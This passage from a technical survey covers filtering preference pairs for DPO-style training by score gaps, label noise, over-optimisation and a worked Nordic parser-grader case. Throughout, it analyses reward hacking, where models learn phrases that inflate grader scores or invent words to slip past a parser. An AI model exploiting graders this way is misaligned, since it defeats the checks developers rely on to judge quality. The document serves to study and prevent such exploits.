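|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
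| 0.05 | 72% | 36% | 18% |
| 0.15 | 29% | 14% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 4% | 2% |

The filter is effective, but it also discards many correct pairs. Out of 1,000 pairs, a threshold of 0.15 removes 229 inverted pairs and 482 correct ones. How well it works also depends on the noise. When $\sigma$ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the share of pairs with a gap of 0.15 that are inverted rises from 14 to 37 percent.

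Large observed gaps also overstate the true difference, which is on average half the observed one when $\tau = \sigma$. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about training in *Less is More*. Random errors in the labels make a model learn weaker preferences than it should. Selecting large gaps favours pairs whose errors agree with the label, which strengthens the learned preferences. The two effects can offset each other, but they may not cancel exactly.

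An inversion rate of 25 percent is plausible. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a separate reward model to check five public preference datasets. In four of them, its preferences matched only 70 to 80 percent of the labels. The fifth, which contains only programming tasks, had fewer mismatches. Some of the mismatches must be the reward model's own mistakes, so the mismatch rate does not directly measure label error.

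### A sweep of the threshold

The exact threshold may matter less in practice than in the calculation. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three rounds of DPO with different minimum gaps. For each prompt, GPT-4o rated the Llama model's answers and one GPT-4o answer on a scale from 0 to 6. A chosen answer needed a rating of at least 5. The last column gives the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval.

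| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average rating of rejected answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

Raising the minimum score gap from 1 to 5 removed 99 percent of the pairs, yet the win rates stayed within 2.4 points of each other. The win rate peaked slightly at a minimum gap of 3, but this may be chance because each result comes from a single run. The sweep shows that a small set of clear pairs can be enough, but it doesn't show that filtering helped, because every run used a filter and stricter filters also meant fewer training updates.

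### Why the filter keeps exploits

The gap filter works on random errors because they rarely produce large gaps. But an exploit produces a large gap whenever only one answer contains it, so the filter keeps the pair, with the exploit in the chosen answer. Requiring a minimum score doesn't help either, because the exploit raises the score.

The filter can even increase the share of exploits in the data it keeps. In the example above, suppose that in 2 percent of pairs, one answer contains a phrase that adds 0.3 to its score without improving it. With no filter, about 2 percent of the chosen answers have scores inflated by the phrase. This share rises to 6 percent at a threshold of 0.15 and 14 percent at 0.25. As the threshold rises from zero to 0.25, the inversion rate in the other pairs falls from 25 to 2 percent, so the data looks cleaner by the usual measure even though the exploit becomes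 seven times as common. With a pass-or-fail grader, every pair has a gap of 1, so the filter removes neither kind of error.

Some evidence supports this argument. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair from a widely used dataset in which the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above a correct one. Any filter that favours large gaps would rank this pair highly. Deng and colleagues took the pairs with the largest gaps under one strong reward model and scored them with another that performs about equally well on a standard test. The preference was often ambiguous under the second model.

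The sweep by Tsai and colleagues gives weak evidence on the other side. As the threshold became stricter, the trained model's average answer shrank from 2,978 to 2,542 characters. It should have grown if longer answers were an exploit that the filter concentrated. But GPT-4o supplied both the ratings and the final verdicts, so the test could not show whether training encouraged anything else that GPT-4o wrongly favours. None of these experiments ran the direct test, which would be to plant a known exploit and vary $\delta$.

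Developers can correct for a known bias. Tsai and colleagues normally required a gap of 2 points, but accepted 1 point when the model's answer beat GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* has a separate check for collapsed output, and a candidate that fails it can be used as a rejected answer but never as a chosen one, however high its score.

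For unknown exploits, a second grader can help if it does not share the first one's blind spots. Deng and colleagues convert each grader's gap into a probability $p_i$ that the label is right, and combine these as

$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

Two graders at 0.9 give a combined probability of 0.99, but one at 0.9 and one at 0.2 give only 0.69, so a pair ranks near the top only if both graders support it. The formula assumes that the graders err independently. Two reward models trained on similar data may both reward the same trick, which would make the combined probability far too high.

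Filters that do not use scores can have the same weakness. In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) drop a pair if its gradient, the change it would make to the model, points against the average gradient of its batch. They assume that most pairs in a batch point in a useful direction. When a grader's mistakes create most of the pairs, as in the earlier example where 68.5 percent compared two wrong answers, this method could drop the good ones.

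### Gaps in DPO's implicit reward

Some methods filter on DPO's implicit reward instead of the grader's score. The implicit gap, $h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)$, measures how much more the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than its reference model does. Some of these methods keep the pairs with small implicit gaps, because a large one suggests that the model has already learned the preference, whereas a large gap in the grader's score suggests that the label is right.

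In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) justify keeping the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps by pointing to the gradient of the DPO loss. The gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the weight is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.27 at 1 and 0.05 at 3. Every implicit gap is zero at the start of training, so they calculated the gaps with a different model already trained with DPO. They then took an 8-billion-parameter model with a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 2.6 percent and trained it on the 10 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps.

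| Preference data | Random 10% | 10% with the smallest implicit gaps | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 16.6% | 17.9% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 19.6% | 20.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 17.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.7% |

A model trained on the selected pairs scored about 1 point higher than one trained on a random tenth of the data. Selection was riskier for training reward models. On Skywork, a reward model trained on the selected pairs was correct on 61 percent of reasoning comparisons, compared with 84 percent for one trained on all pairs.

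The method also has a weakness when labels are unreliable. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, so they first select the pairs where the other model most strongly prefers the rejected answer. Some of these pairs are hard examples, and others are mislabelled. Their gradient argument covers only gaps of zero or more.

Deng and colleagues recommended the opposite, keeping pairs with large gaps in both the grader's score and the implicit reward of a small model trained on a sample of the data. The two kinds of gap were only weakly correlated. Models trained on the 10 percent of UltraFeedback they selected scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval than models trained on all of it. Both rules could beat the full dataset if part of the benefit comes from training on fewer pairs. In the results above, training on even a random tenth of Skywork worked better than training on the whole dataset.

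Huang, Wu and colleagues combine the two gaps. At the optimum of the DPO objective, the implicit gap equals the grader's gap, so the difference between them measures how much the model still has to learn from a pair. But a plain difference favours grading errors. In the pair with the wrong answer, the grader's gap was 6.2 and the model's was −5.5, since the model preferred the correct answer. The difference is 11.7, nearly seven times the average. They therefore use absolute values:

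$$M = |r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)| - |h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)|$$

This gives the pair a score of 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. But the formula treats a confidently wrong model like a confidently right one, so it can also discard pairs that would correct a real mistake.

To test this, they kept the top 40 percent of pairs, about 24,000, and trained two models with SimPO. This variant of DPO needs no reference model because its implicit reward is the average log-probability per token multiplied by $\beta$. Training on these pairs raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other, compared with training on a random 40 percent. It also did better than training on pairs selected by either gap alone.

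### Limiting the influence of large implicit gaps

A threshold can also sit inside the loss. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, start from SimPO and measure the gap as a ratio. If $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected answers, the ratio gap is

$$m = \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}$$

Average log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1.0 give a ratio of 0.33, and doubling both doesn't change it. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1, and $\beta$ cancels out. This works because log-probabilities, unlike a reward model's scores, have a natural zero.

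Training pushes $m$ up towards a target $\xi$, and pairs that have passed the target have almost no effect on training. Without this cut-off, the loss pulls well-separated answers back together, and the win rate of one Llama model fell from 57.5 to 21.7 percent.

Fan, Wu and colleagues set $\xi$ from the distribution of ratio gaps before training. They use the 95th percentile for data labelled by a strong reward model, which can separate answers of similar quality, and the 99.9th for data labelled by a weaker one. Lowering the first to the 90th percentile reduced the win rate by 1.1 points, and lowering the second to the 97th reduced it by 0.8. The method beat SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points on four combinations of model and data.

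*P²-DPO* measures how much more probable the chosen answer is than the rejected one under the reference model, and keeps the middle 95 percent of pairs. None of these rules checks whether the grader was right. A pair that rewards an exploit the model has not yet learned can have a small implicit gap and look like a useful hard example.

### Dividing the gap by the distance between answers

Two answers with very different scores usually differ in many other ways too, and the model may learn those differences instead. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure that rewards a large gap between otherwise similar answers:

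$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the reward gap, $e$ is the number of token edits that turn one answer into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A gap of 0.04 with a denominator of 500 gives 0.00002. A smaller gap of 0.03 with a denominator of 250 gives 0.00003, so the second pair ranks higher.

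Huang and Goyal trained small models on many datasets and compared each dataset's average DCRM with the improvement on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. The correlations for the two distances were −0.51 and −0.55, so similarity between the answers predicted improvement slightly better than the reward gap did.

They also used DCRM to select pairs. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the usual method of pairing the best and worst of five samples gave a win rate of 22.8 percent. Picking the pair with the highest DCRM from the same samples gave 24.8 percent, although the average reward gap was 15 percent smaller. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose only from 22.36 to 22.41 percent. When they ignored the reward gap and picked the most similar answers, that model's win rate fell to 14.8 percent.

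A language model listed the three most prominent differences between the answers in each of 200 pairs. For the 7-billion-parameter model's best-and-worst pairs, the chosen answer was better on a relevant quality, such as helpfulness, in only 42 percent of these differences. Training on these pairs changed that model's answers in roughly the same proportions, including in irrelevant features such as tone.

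DCRM should therefore reduce accidental differences in style, but it may favour exploits. If adding one phrase to an answer sharply raises its score, the versions with and without the phrase have a large score gap and almost no distance between them, so DCRM would rank that pair near the top.

### Easy prompts and changing scales

A fixed threshold changes the mix of prompts as well as the number of pairs. Suppose the answers to an easy prompt score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and those to a hard one score 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.25 keeps pairs from the easy prompt and removes the hard prompt entirely, even if its best answer is a real improvement. Raising the threshold also leaves worse rejected answers, as in the sweep by Tsai and colleagues, so the model trains on fewer of the fine distinctions it may still get wrong.

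Djuhera and colleagues found that reward scores correlated strongly with how well-written the prompts were, so filtering on the scores can also select for prompt quality. They concluded that neither signal was enough alone. They built a mixture from all five datasets using reward scores, prompt quality and task type. It was 30 percent smaller than the best single dataset and gave better results on key benchmarks.

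Fixed thresholds do not transfer between graders. The threshold of 0.2 used in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* would remove most of Huang and Goyal's data, where even the best-and-worst pairs had average gaps of about 0.04 or less. A percentile transfers more easily, but the same percentile can correspond to very different gaps. In the ξ-DPO experiments, the 99.9th percentile was a gap of 0.9 in one dataset and 0.45 in another.

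### Choosing the threshold

The inversion formula gives a starting point that needs only two measurements. Draw two random answers to each of a few hundred prompts, and let people or another independent evaluator pick the better one. Let $q$ be the share of pairs that the grader ranks the wrong way round, and $S$ the root mean square of the score gaps. In the normal model, $S = \sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$ and $\sigma/\tau = \tan(\pi q)$. For pairs at the threshold to be inverted 10 percent of the time,

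$$\delta = 1.28\, S \tan(\pi q)$$

With $S = 0.14$, the threshold is 0.18 when $q = 0.25$ and 0.09 when $q = 0.15$. Both measurements need random pairs because the larger gaps in best-and-worst pairs would distort them.

The next step is to sort the pairs that training would use by gap and check some from each part of the range, especially the top. If the errors are random, the inversion rate should fall steadily towards zero as the gap grows. If it levels off or rises among the largest gaps, the grader is probably rewarding something other than quality. Raising $\delta$ would then make the data worse, so the grader should be fixed first.

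A model trained on the filtered pairs should also outperform one trained for the same number of updates on a random subset of the same size. Otherwise, any gain may come only from using less data. It is worth trying two or three thresholds around the calculated one, as Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues did for Icelandic, and comparing the results using an independent evaluator. If the filter removes the hard prompts, setting a separate percentile for each type of prompt keeps them in the data but also lets in more inverted pairs. The threshold also needs recalculating when the grader changes or the model improves, since both alter the distribution of gaps.

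## Choosing between stored pairs, repeated rounds and online training

A developer with a grader and a rule for building pairs must still decide how often to grade the model's new answers. The developer can grade once and train on the stored pairs, repeat grading and training in rounds, or grade at every update, as in online training. Frequent grading gives the model more chances to produce answers that exploit the grader's faults, but it also corrects mistakes that training on stored pairs can introduce on its own.

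### Exposure to the grader's faults

The earlier example was a phrase that earns the top score and appears in one answer in a thousand. If each pair is built from five samples, about 0.5 percent of pairs have the phrase in the chosen answer. An exploit that the model writes once in ten million answers has only a 0.5 percent chance of appearing in a file built from 50,000 answers, and if it doesn't appear, no pair rewards it.

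Now suppose that training on these pairs raises the rate of the common exploit from 0.1 to 2 percent. In a second round, 9.6 percent of prompts have at least one exploit among their five samples, so the exploit is almost 20 times as common among the chosen answers as in the first round. Online training shortens this cycle to a single update. It also involves grading more text, since 1,000 updates with 512 answers each produce about half a million answers.

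Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this feedback makes exploits spread. They assume that the grader accepts every correct answer and that training follows the exact average gradient. Let $p$ be the share of all answers that the grader accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The log-odds $z = \log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$ then change at the rate

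$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H - s_G)^\top (s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $s_H$, $s_G$ and $s_N$ are the gradients of the log-probability of wrong answers that pass (exploits), correct answers and rejected answers, respectively. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers. If it is negative and outweighs the second term, exploits become rarer. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so it reinforces exploits more strongly when they are already common. In a file of stored pairs, by contrast, the share of exploits stays fixed once sampling ends.

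Training on stored pairs can still reinforce the exploits they contain. In the simplified setting that Kim and colleagues analyse, a DPO update raises an answer's probability whenever the answer wins more of its comparisons than the implicit reward predicts. An answer that uses an exploit to win every comparison always meets this condition, because no finite implicit reward predicts a 100 percent win rate.

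### Comparisons of stored-pair and online training

The Icelandic experiment by Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues is the most direct comparison of these methods on one faulty grader, a parser. With two online methods, the grader's score rose while an independent parser's score fell. With DPO on filtered pairs, both scores rose.

A comparison in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), using a 1-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts, fits the same pattern. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO, and SignCert-PO gives less weight to answers whose advantage is ambiguous under the reward model.

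| Method | Best win rate during training | Win rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.3% | 49.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 55.8% | 21.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 62.1% | 60.0% |

Dr. GRPO reached a higher peak than DPO but then lost most of its gains. The comparison is not entirely fair because DPO learned directly from the preferences while Dr. GRPO optimised a separate reward model, and the DPO result was the best from several settings. SignCert-PO's result also suggests that correcting the training method can prevent much of the collapse.

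When the grader is reliable, the same feedback helps. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared methods on grade-school mathematics. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, online training did slightly worse than the best offline methods and used 46 times as much compute. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, online training solved 58.0 percent of problems, compared with 49.8 percent for DPO, because the larger model found enough correct solutions to learn from. Of 20 DPO variants tested at this size, only one differed significantly from the original, and it was worse. The choice between stored and fresh answers therefore mattered more than the choice of DPO variant.

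Some developers train on stored pairs first and go online afterwards. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a larger $\beta$ in the first stage led to more reward hacking in the second, even though a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its reference and so should make the second stage safer. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with three values of $\beta$, then optimised each version online against learned reward models. Their measure of accumulated reward hacking was 31.1 at the smallest $\beta$, 43.0 at the middle value and 145.8 at the largest.

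This is weak evidence, partly because three results fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The measure subtracts the relative change in accuracy from the relative change in the proxy reward and counts only positive values, but the difference was negative for most of training and fell as low as −3 million in one run. The value of $\beta$ also set the penalty in the online stage, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the first stage. The proposed cause, that a large $\beta$ makes the model's answers less varied, has little support because the three versions had almost the same entropy before online training.

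### A failure without a fooled grader

Stored pairs limit a model's exposure to the grader, but training on them can still make the model worse. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this in text-to-SQL, the task of translating a question into a database query. The experiments used Bird, which has 9,428 training questions about large, realistic databases and a reference query for each question.

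They first fine-tuned ten models, with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, on the reference queries. Each model then wrote 16 queries per question, and a program ran them on the database. A query counted as correct if it returned exactly the same result as the reference query. They paired correct and incorrect queries at random, as is usual, which gave 1,500 to 2,500 pairs per model, and then trained each model with DPO for eight passes over its pairs.

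DPO made six of the ten models less accurate when each gave its most likely query. The changes were small, between −1.3 and +0.8 points. All ten models improved slightly when the researchers sampled queries at random instead.

One 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had a more serious problem. Its accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the average implicit reward of its own answers kept rising. After DPO, its queries were 27 percent longer, and the share that the database could not run had risen from 2.0 to 19.6 percent. In one of these broken queries, the highest reward went to an incorrect token that appeared nowhere in the training data. This model had gained 0.2 points in the main comparison, so it was not one of the six.

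Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the model did not exploit a flaw in the database check. Queries that do not run fail the check, but it was not run on these because grading had finished before DPO began. Online training would have given them no reward, although Liu and colleagues considered it infeasible because running so many queries takes too much memory and processor time.

The reward that rose was DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Its average over the model's own answers is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. A rising average therefore means the model is moving away from its reference, whether its answers are getting better or worse.

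The check did make mistakes. Running many queries in parallel caused some correct ones to time out, so the check marked them as wrong. On Spider, an older dataset with much smaller databases, a wrong query can return the right result by coincidence. But neither kind of error explains why so many queries stopped running.

Several changes to the training method brought little improvement. The Qwen model's accuracy was 58.8 percent before DPO. It fell to 57.6 percent with half the usual $\beta$ and to 57.8 percent with twice the usual $\beta$. Adding ordinary training on the correct queries raised it to 60.0 percent.

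Training on written reasoning worked better. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini each question with its reference query and asked for 16 step-by-step solutions. They fine-tuned the models on these solutions, sampled new solutions from the fine-tuned models, and labeled each pair by running only the final query in each solution. DPO then improved all ten models, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. The table shows how the Qwen model's queries changed.

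| | Query only, before DPO | Query only, after DPO | With reasoning, before DPO | With reasoning, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 173 | 219 | 178 | 182 |
| Queries that do not run | 2.0% | 19.6% | 7.6% | 5.1% |

With reasoning, the implicit reward levelled off when accuracy did. Liu and colleagues argue that the reasoning steps give DPO something to learn from besides the final query. DPO fixed 32 percent of table-joining errors with reasoning, compared with 16 percent without it. But the reasoning models also had 16 times as many fine-tuning examples, which may account for part of the difference.

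The presence of reasoning mattered more than its quality, but quality also mattered. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, DPO raised accuracy from 40.9 to 59.1 percent, which only matched the version trained without reasoning.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

The text-to-SQL result matches an earlier finding about DPO and similar methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tested DPO and two related methods with seven values of $\beta$, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

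As the models moved away from their reference, the win rate rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, many runs peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model drifted furthest and got worse soonest. A formula from earlier work on learned reward models fitted the win rates well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

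The peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data, so a developer must measure quality during training to locate the peak.

For DPO, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had a clear relationship with the win rate. IPO was the most stable of the three methods. It penalises the squared distance from a fixed margin, so unlike DPO, it stops pushing the two answers apart once they reach that margin.

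Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the loss, which depends only on the probabilities of the two answers in each pair, relative to the reference. Suppose the chosen answer has probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. If these fall to 0.04 and 0.01, the loss stays the same because the ratio between them has not changed. But answers that appear in no pair now have 95 percent of the probability, up from 50 percent. In a small test with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

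### Keeping the chosen answer likely

Training can therefore widen the margin while making the chosen answer less likely. In the worst cases that *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes, probability moves from the chosen answer to answers with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it refuse less often. This tends to happen when the model's internal representations of the two answers are similar, and removing the most similar pairs prevented it. Removing those pairs conflicts with DCRM, which favours pairs that differ by only a few words, although the two methods measure similarity differently.

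A moderate fall in the probability of the chosen answers may be harmless. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on these answers, so almost any change from that model makes them less likely. Rafailov and colleagues found that the win rate rose at first as this probability fell, and dropped only when the probability fell too far.

An anchor is an extra term in the loss that limits this fall. *SAGA* offers an optional one:

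$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max\big(0,\; \log \pi_0(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero unless the chosen answer has become less likely than it was under the original model. Suppose both answers start with a log-probability of −20, and $\beta = 0.1$. If they fall to −25 and −40, the margin is $0.1 \times 15 = 1.5$ and the DPO loss is 0.20. If they end at −20 and −35, the DPO loss is the same. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the anchor adds 0.25 to the loss in the first case and nothing in the second, so training favours the second.

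DPO-Positive, an earlier method, puts the same penalty inside the logistic function:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big)\Big)$$

A pair then needs a wider margin to reach the same loss if its chosen answer has become less likely. Base-anchored preference optimisation (BAPO), which gave *SAGA*'s anchor its name, protects a separate answer generated by the original model instead of the chosen one.

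Other anchors set a different floor or none. *mDPO* (2024) adds a term that pushes the chosen answer's implicit reward above a fixed value $\delta$. *SLIME* (2026) adds $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which keeps raising the chosen answer's probability even when it is already higher than at the start of training. *SLIME* also limits how far training can lower the probability of tokens in the rejected answer, because rejected answers are often fluent and partly correct.

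Anchors do not always help. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues found that their anchor kept Danish text more fluent but somewhat lowered parse success, while Icelandic did better without it. An anchor also keeps the grader's chosen answer likely, even if that answer won through an exploit.

### Rarely seen answers and POWER-DL

Stored pairs cover some answers much better than others, and when an answer appears only once, one unlucky label can decide how training treats it. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes two types of reward hacking that can result. In Type I, a poor answer wins a rare comparison by chance, and training makes the model much more likely to give that answer. In Type II, a good answer loses a rare comparison, and training leaves the model worse than when it started.

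Such accidents are common under the Bradley-Terry model, where an answer that is 1 point worse still wins 27 percent of the time. Rashidinejad and Tian constructed examples with three possible answers in which DPO and several of its variants fail in each way with probability at least 10 percent, for any $\beta$ and any number of pairs. Staying close to the reference model did not prevent either failure.

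Their method, POWER-DL, has a separate remedy for each type. The first is a new loss, POWER:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)+1}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)+1}{|y_l|}\right]\right)-\eta\beta\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens and $\eta$ is a constant. The last term is an anchor. An answer that is often chosen gets many such pushes, and one that won a single lucky comparison gets only one. In the Type I example, this is enough to recover the best possible model, but POWER still fails in the Type II example.

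The second remedy, dynamic labels, addresses Type II by letting the label change during training. A label of 1 means that the chosen answer is certainly better. For a pair that appears once, each update moves the label a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards the probability that the model gives to this preference. If that probability stays at 0.2 and $\gamma = 0.5$, the label goes from 1 to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3. The pair has no effect once the label reaches 0.2. When many comparisons support the same preference, the model learns it before the label fades.

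Rashidinejad and Tian tested the method on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Starting model and data | DPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 7,000 existing pairs | 18.5% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| Instruct model, its own answers to the same prompts | 40.9% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| Base model, 61,000 existing pairs | 22.5% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
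| Instruct model, its own answers to the same prompts | 44.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

Both parts helped in every setting. POWER-DL also maintained or improved mathematics scores, which some of the other methods lowered considerably.

POWER-DL treats errors as the result of chance in sparse data, but a deterministic grader's errors follow a pattern. The method might discount an exploit that appears in only a few pairs. If the exploit wins in hundreds of pairs, the data support it as consistently as they would a real improvement, and the model learns it. Rashidinejad and Tian leave the interaction between these two kinds of error to future work.

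### Deciding the number of rounds

Repeated rounds reduce the problem of unseen answers, because each round grades what the current model writes. Each round also needs a reference model, and many pipelines use the model from the previous round. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that any bias that model has picked up then becomes part of the next round's starting point.

The closed-form optimum shows how much this choice matters. If every round reaches the optimum for the same score $r$, and each new model becomes the next reference, then after $T$ rounds

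$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the same as one round with $\beta$ divided by $T$. In the earlier example, two answers have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and scores 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, the second answer's probability rises to 0.45 after one round, 0.86 after two and 0.98 after three. If the original model remains the reference, the optimum stays at 0.45 however many rounds there are.

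Studies in which the grader improves between rounds are a poor guide to training with automatic checks. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round as the reward models became more accurate, with little further improvement after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust approach, but it limited how far the model could improve. A parser or test suite does not improve between rounds, so each new round gives the model another chance to find flaws in the check without making the check any harder to exploit.

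The grader's own score cannot show when to stop training. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues stopped when another pass no longer improved a score on held-out prompts. For Icelandic, an independent parser produced this score, and one pass was enough. For Danish, the parser that supplied the reward also produced the held-out score, which is a weaker safeguard because the parser will miss the same kinds of errors on new prompts.

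A developer can apply the same rule with an independent evaluator. Saving several checkpoints within each round helps, since quality may peak long before the round ends. The evaluation set also has to be large enough to detect the expected gain. With 400 prompts and a success rate of 75 percent, the standard error of one score is about 2.2 points, so a 1-point gain does not justify another round. Choosing the best of many checkpoints favours lucky results, so the final score needs to come from a separate test set.

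Between rounds, developers can also read the new chosen answers and fix the grader before training continues. Online training has no such pause unless the developer schedules one, so it is better suited to graders that have held up under a deliberate search for exploits. It is also better suited to models that already solve enough of the problems to learn from their own successes.

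## A worked case: training Nordic language models on a parser's verdicts

Score-weighted Adaptive Generation Alignment (SAGA), which Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues published in August 2026 and revised in October, follows all the steps described so far, with a parser as the grader. Small Nordic models make grammatical mistakes that native speakers notice at once. For example, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-SW3 often uses the wrong case when it continues the Icelandic for "The parliament approved the bill on". The researchers wanted to reduce such mistakes in Danish, Icelandic and Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian, without human labels.

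### What the parsers check

*A Wide-Coverage Context-Free Grammar for Icelandic and an Accompanying Parsing System* (Þorsteinsson, Óladóttir and Loftsson, 2019) describes how Greynir, the Icelandic grader, enforces agreement through its hand-written grammar. A rule for noun phrases expands into 24 versions, one for each combination of four cases, two numbers and three genders, and the determiner and noun must both fit the same version. The full grammar has about 19,000 such rules. If no combination of rules fits a sentence, Greynir returns no tree, which is how it detects a wrong case.

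Greynir rejects some correct sentences and can accept incorrect ones. It finds a parse tree for about 90 percent of the sentences on Icelandic news sites. The failures include sports results and foreign text, but also correct sentences that the grammar doesn't cover. In a separate test on 300 correct modern sentences, it rejected 11.7 percent, which were verbless fragments from parliamentary text. Incorrect sentences can pass because Greynir treats a word as a singular noun that fits any of the four cases if it can't find the word in its dictionary or break it into known parts. A model could therefore avoid case errors by inventing words.

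Each tree also gets a score, which is the sum of hand-tuned values for its words and constructions. Common constructions raise the score and unusual ones lower it. Þorsteinsson and colleagues designed the score to choose between different readings of one sentence. SAGA uses it to compare different sentences, so a continuation can score higher by being more conventional without being more correct.

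For Danish and Norwegian, the grader is spaCy, a software library whose parsers learn from annotated sentences. Such parsers assign a tree to almost any string of words, so SAGA adds its own conditions. A valid sentence must have a single main verb at the root of the tree, a subject, and at least five tokens. These conditions test whether the text forms a complete clause, a weaker test than Greynir's. They don't rule out a doubled article, such as the *et et* ("a a") in one of the untrained model's Danish continuations.

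### The two reward formulas

SAGA combines the parser's output with a measure of lexical diversity. For a continuation $g$, coverage $c$ is the share of its sentences that parse validly. Diversity $m$ is the share of different words within a window of 20 tokens, averaged as the window moves through the text. If no sentence is valid, the reward is −1. Otherwise, the Danish and Norwegian reward is

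$$R(g) = 0.5 + 0.5\,(0.5c + 0.3d + 0.2m)$$

where $d$ is the average depth of the valid trees divided by five, with a maximum of 1. Deeper trees come from sentences with more nested phrases.

Suppose both sentences of one continuation parse, with $c = 1$, $d = 0.8$ and $m = 0.9$. The bracket is $0.5 + 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.92$, so the reward is 0.96. In another continuation, only one of two sentences parses, with $c = 0.5$, $d = 0.6$ and $m = 0.85$. The bracket is 0.60, so the reward is 0.80. The gap of 0.16 just exceeds the Danish threshold of $\delta = 0.15$. Coverage accounts for 0.125 of the gap, depth for 0.03 and diversity for only 0.005.

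Diversity can change the Danish score by at most 0.10, so it cannot create a pair on its own at this threshold. It can still determine which continuation scores highest when several parse equally well.

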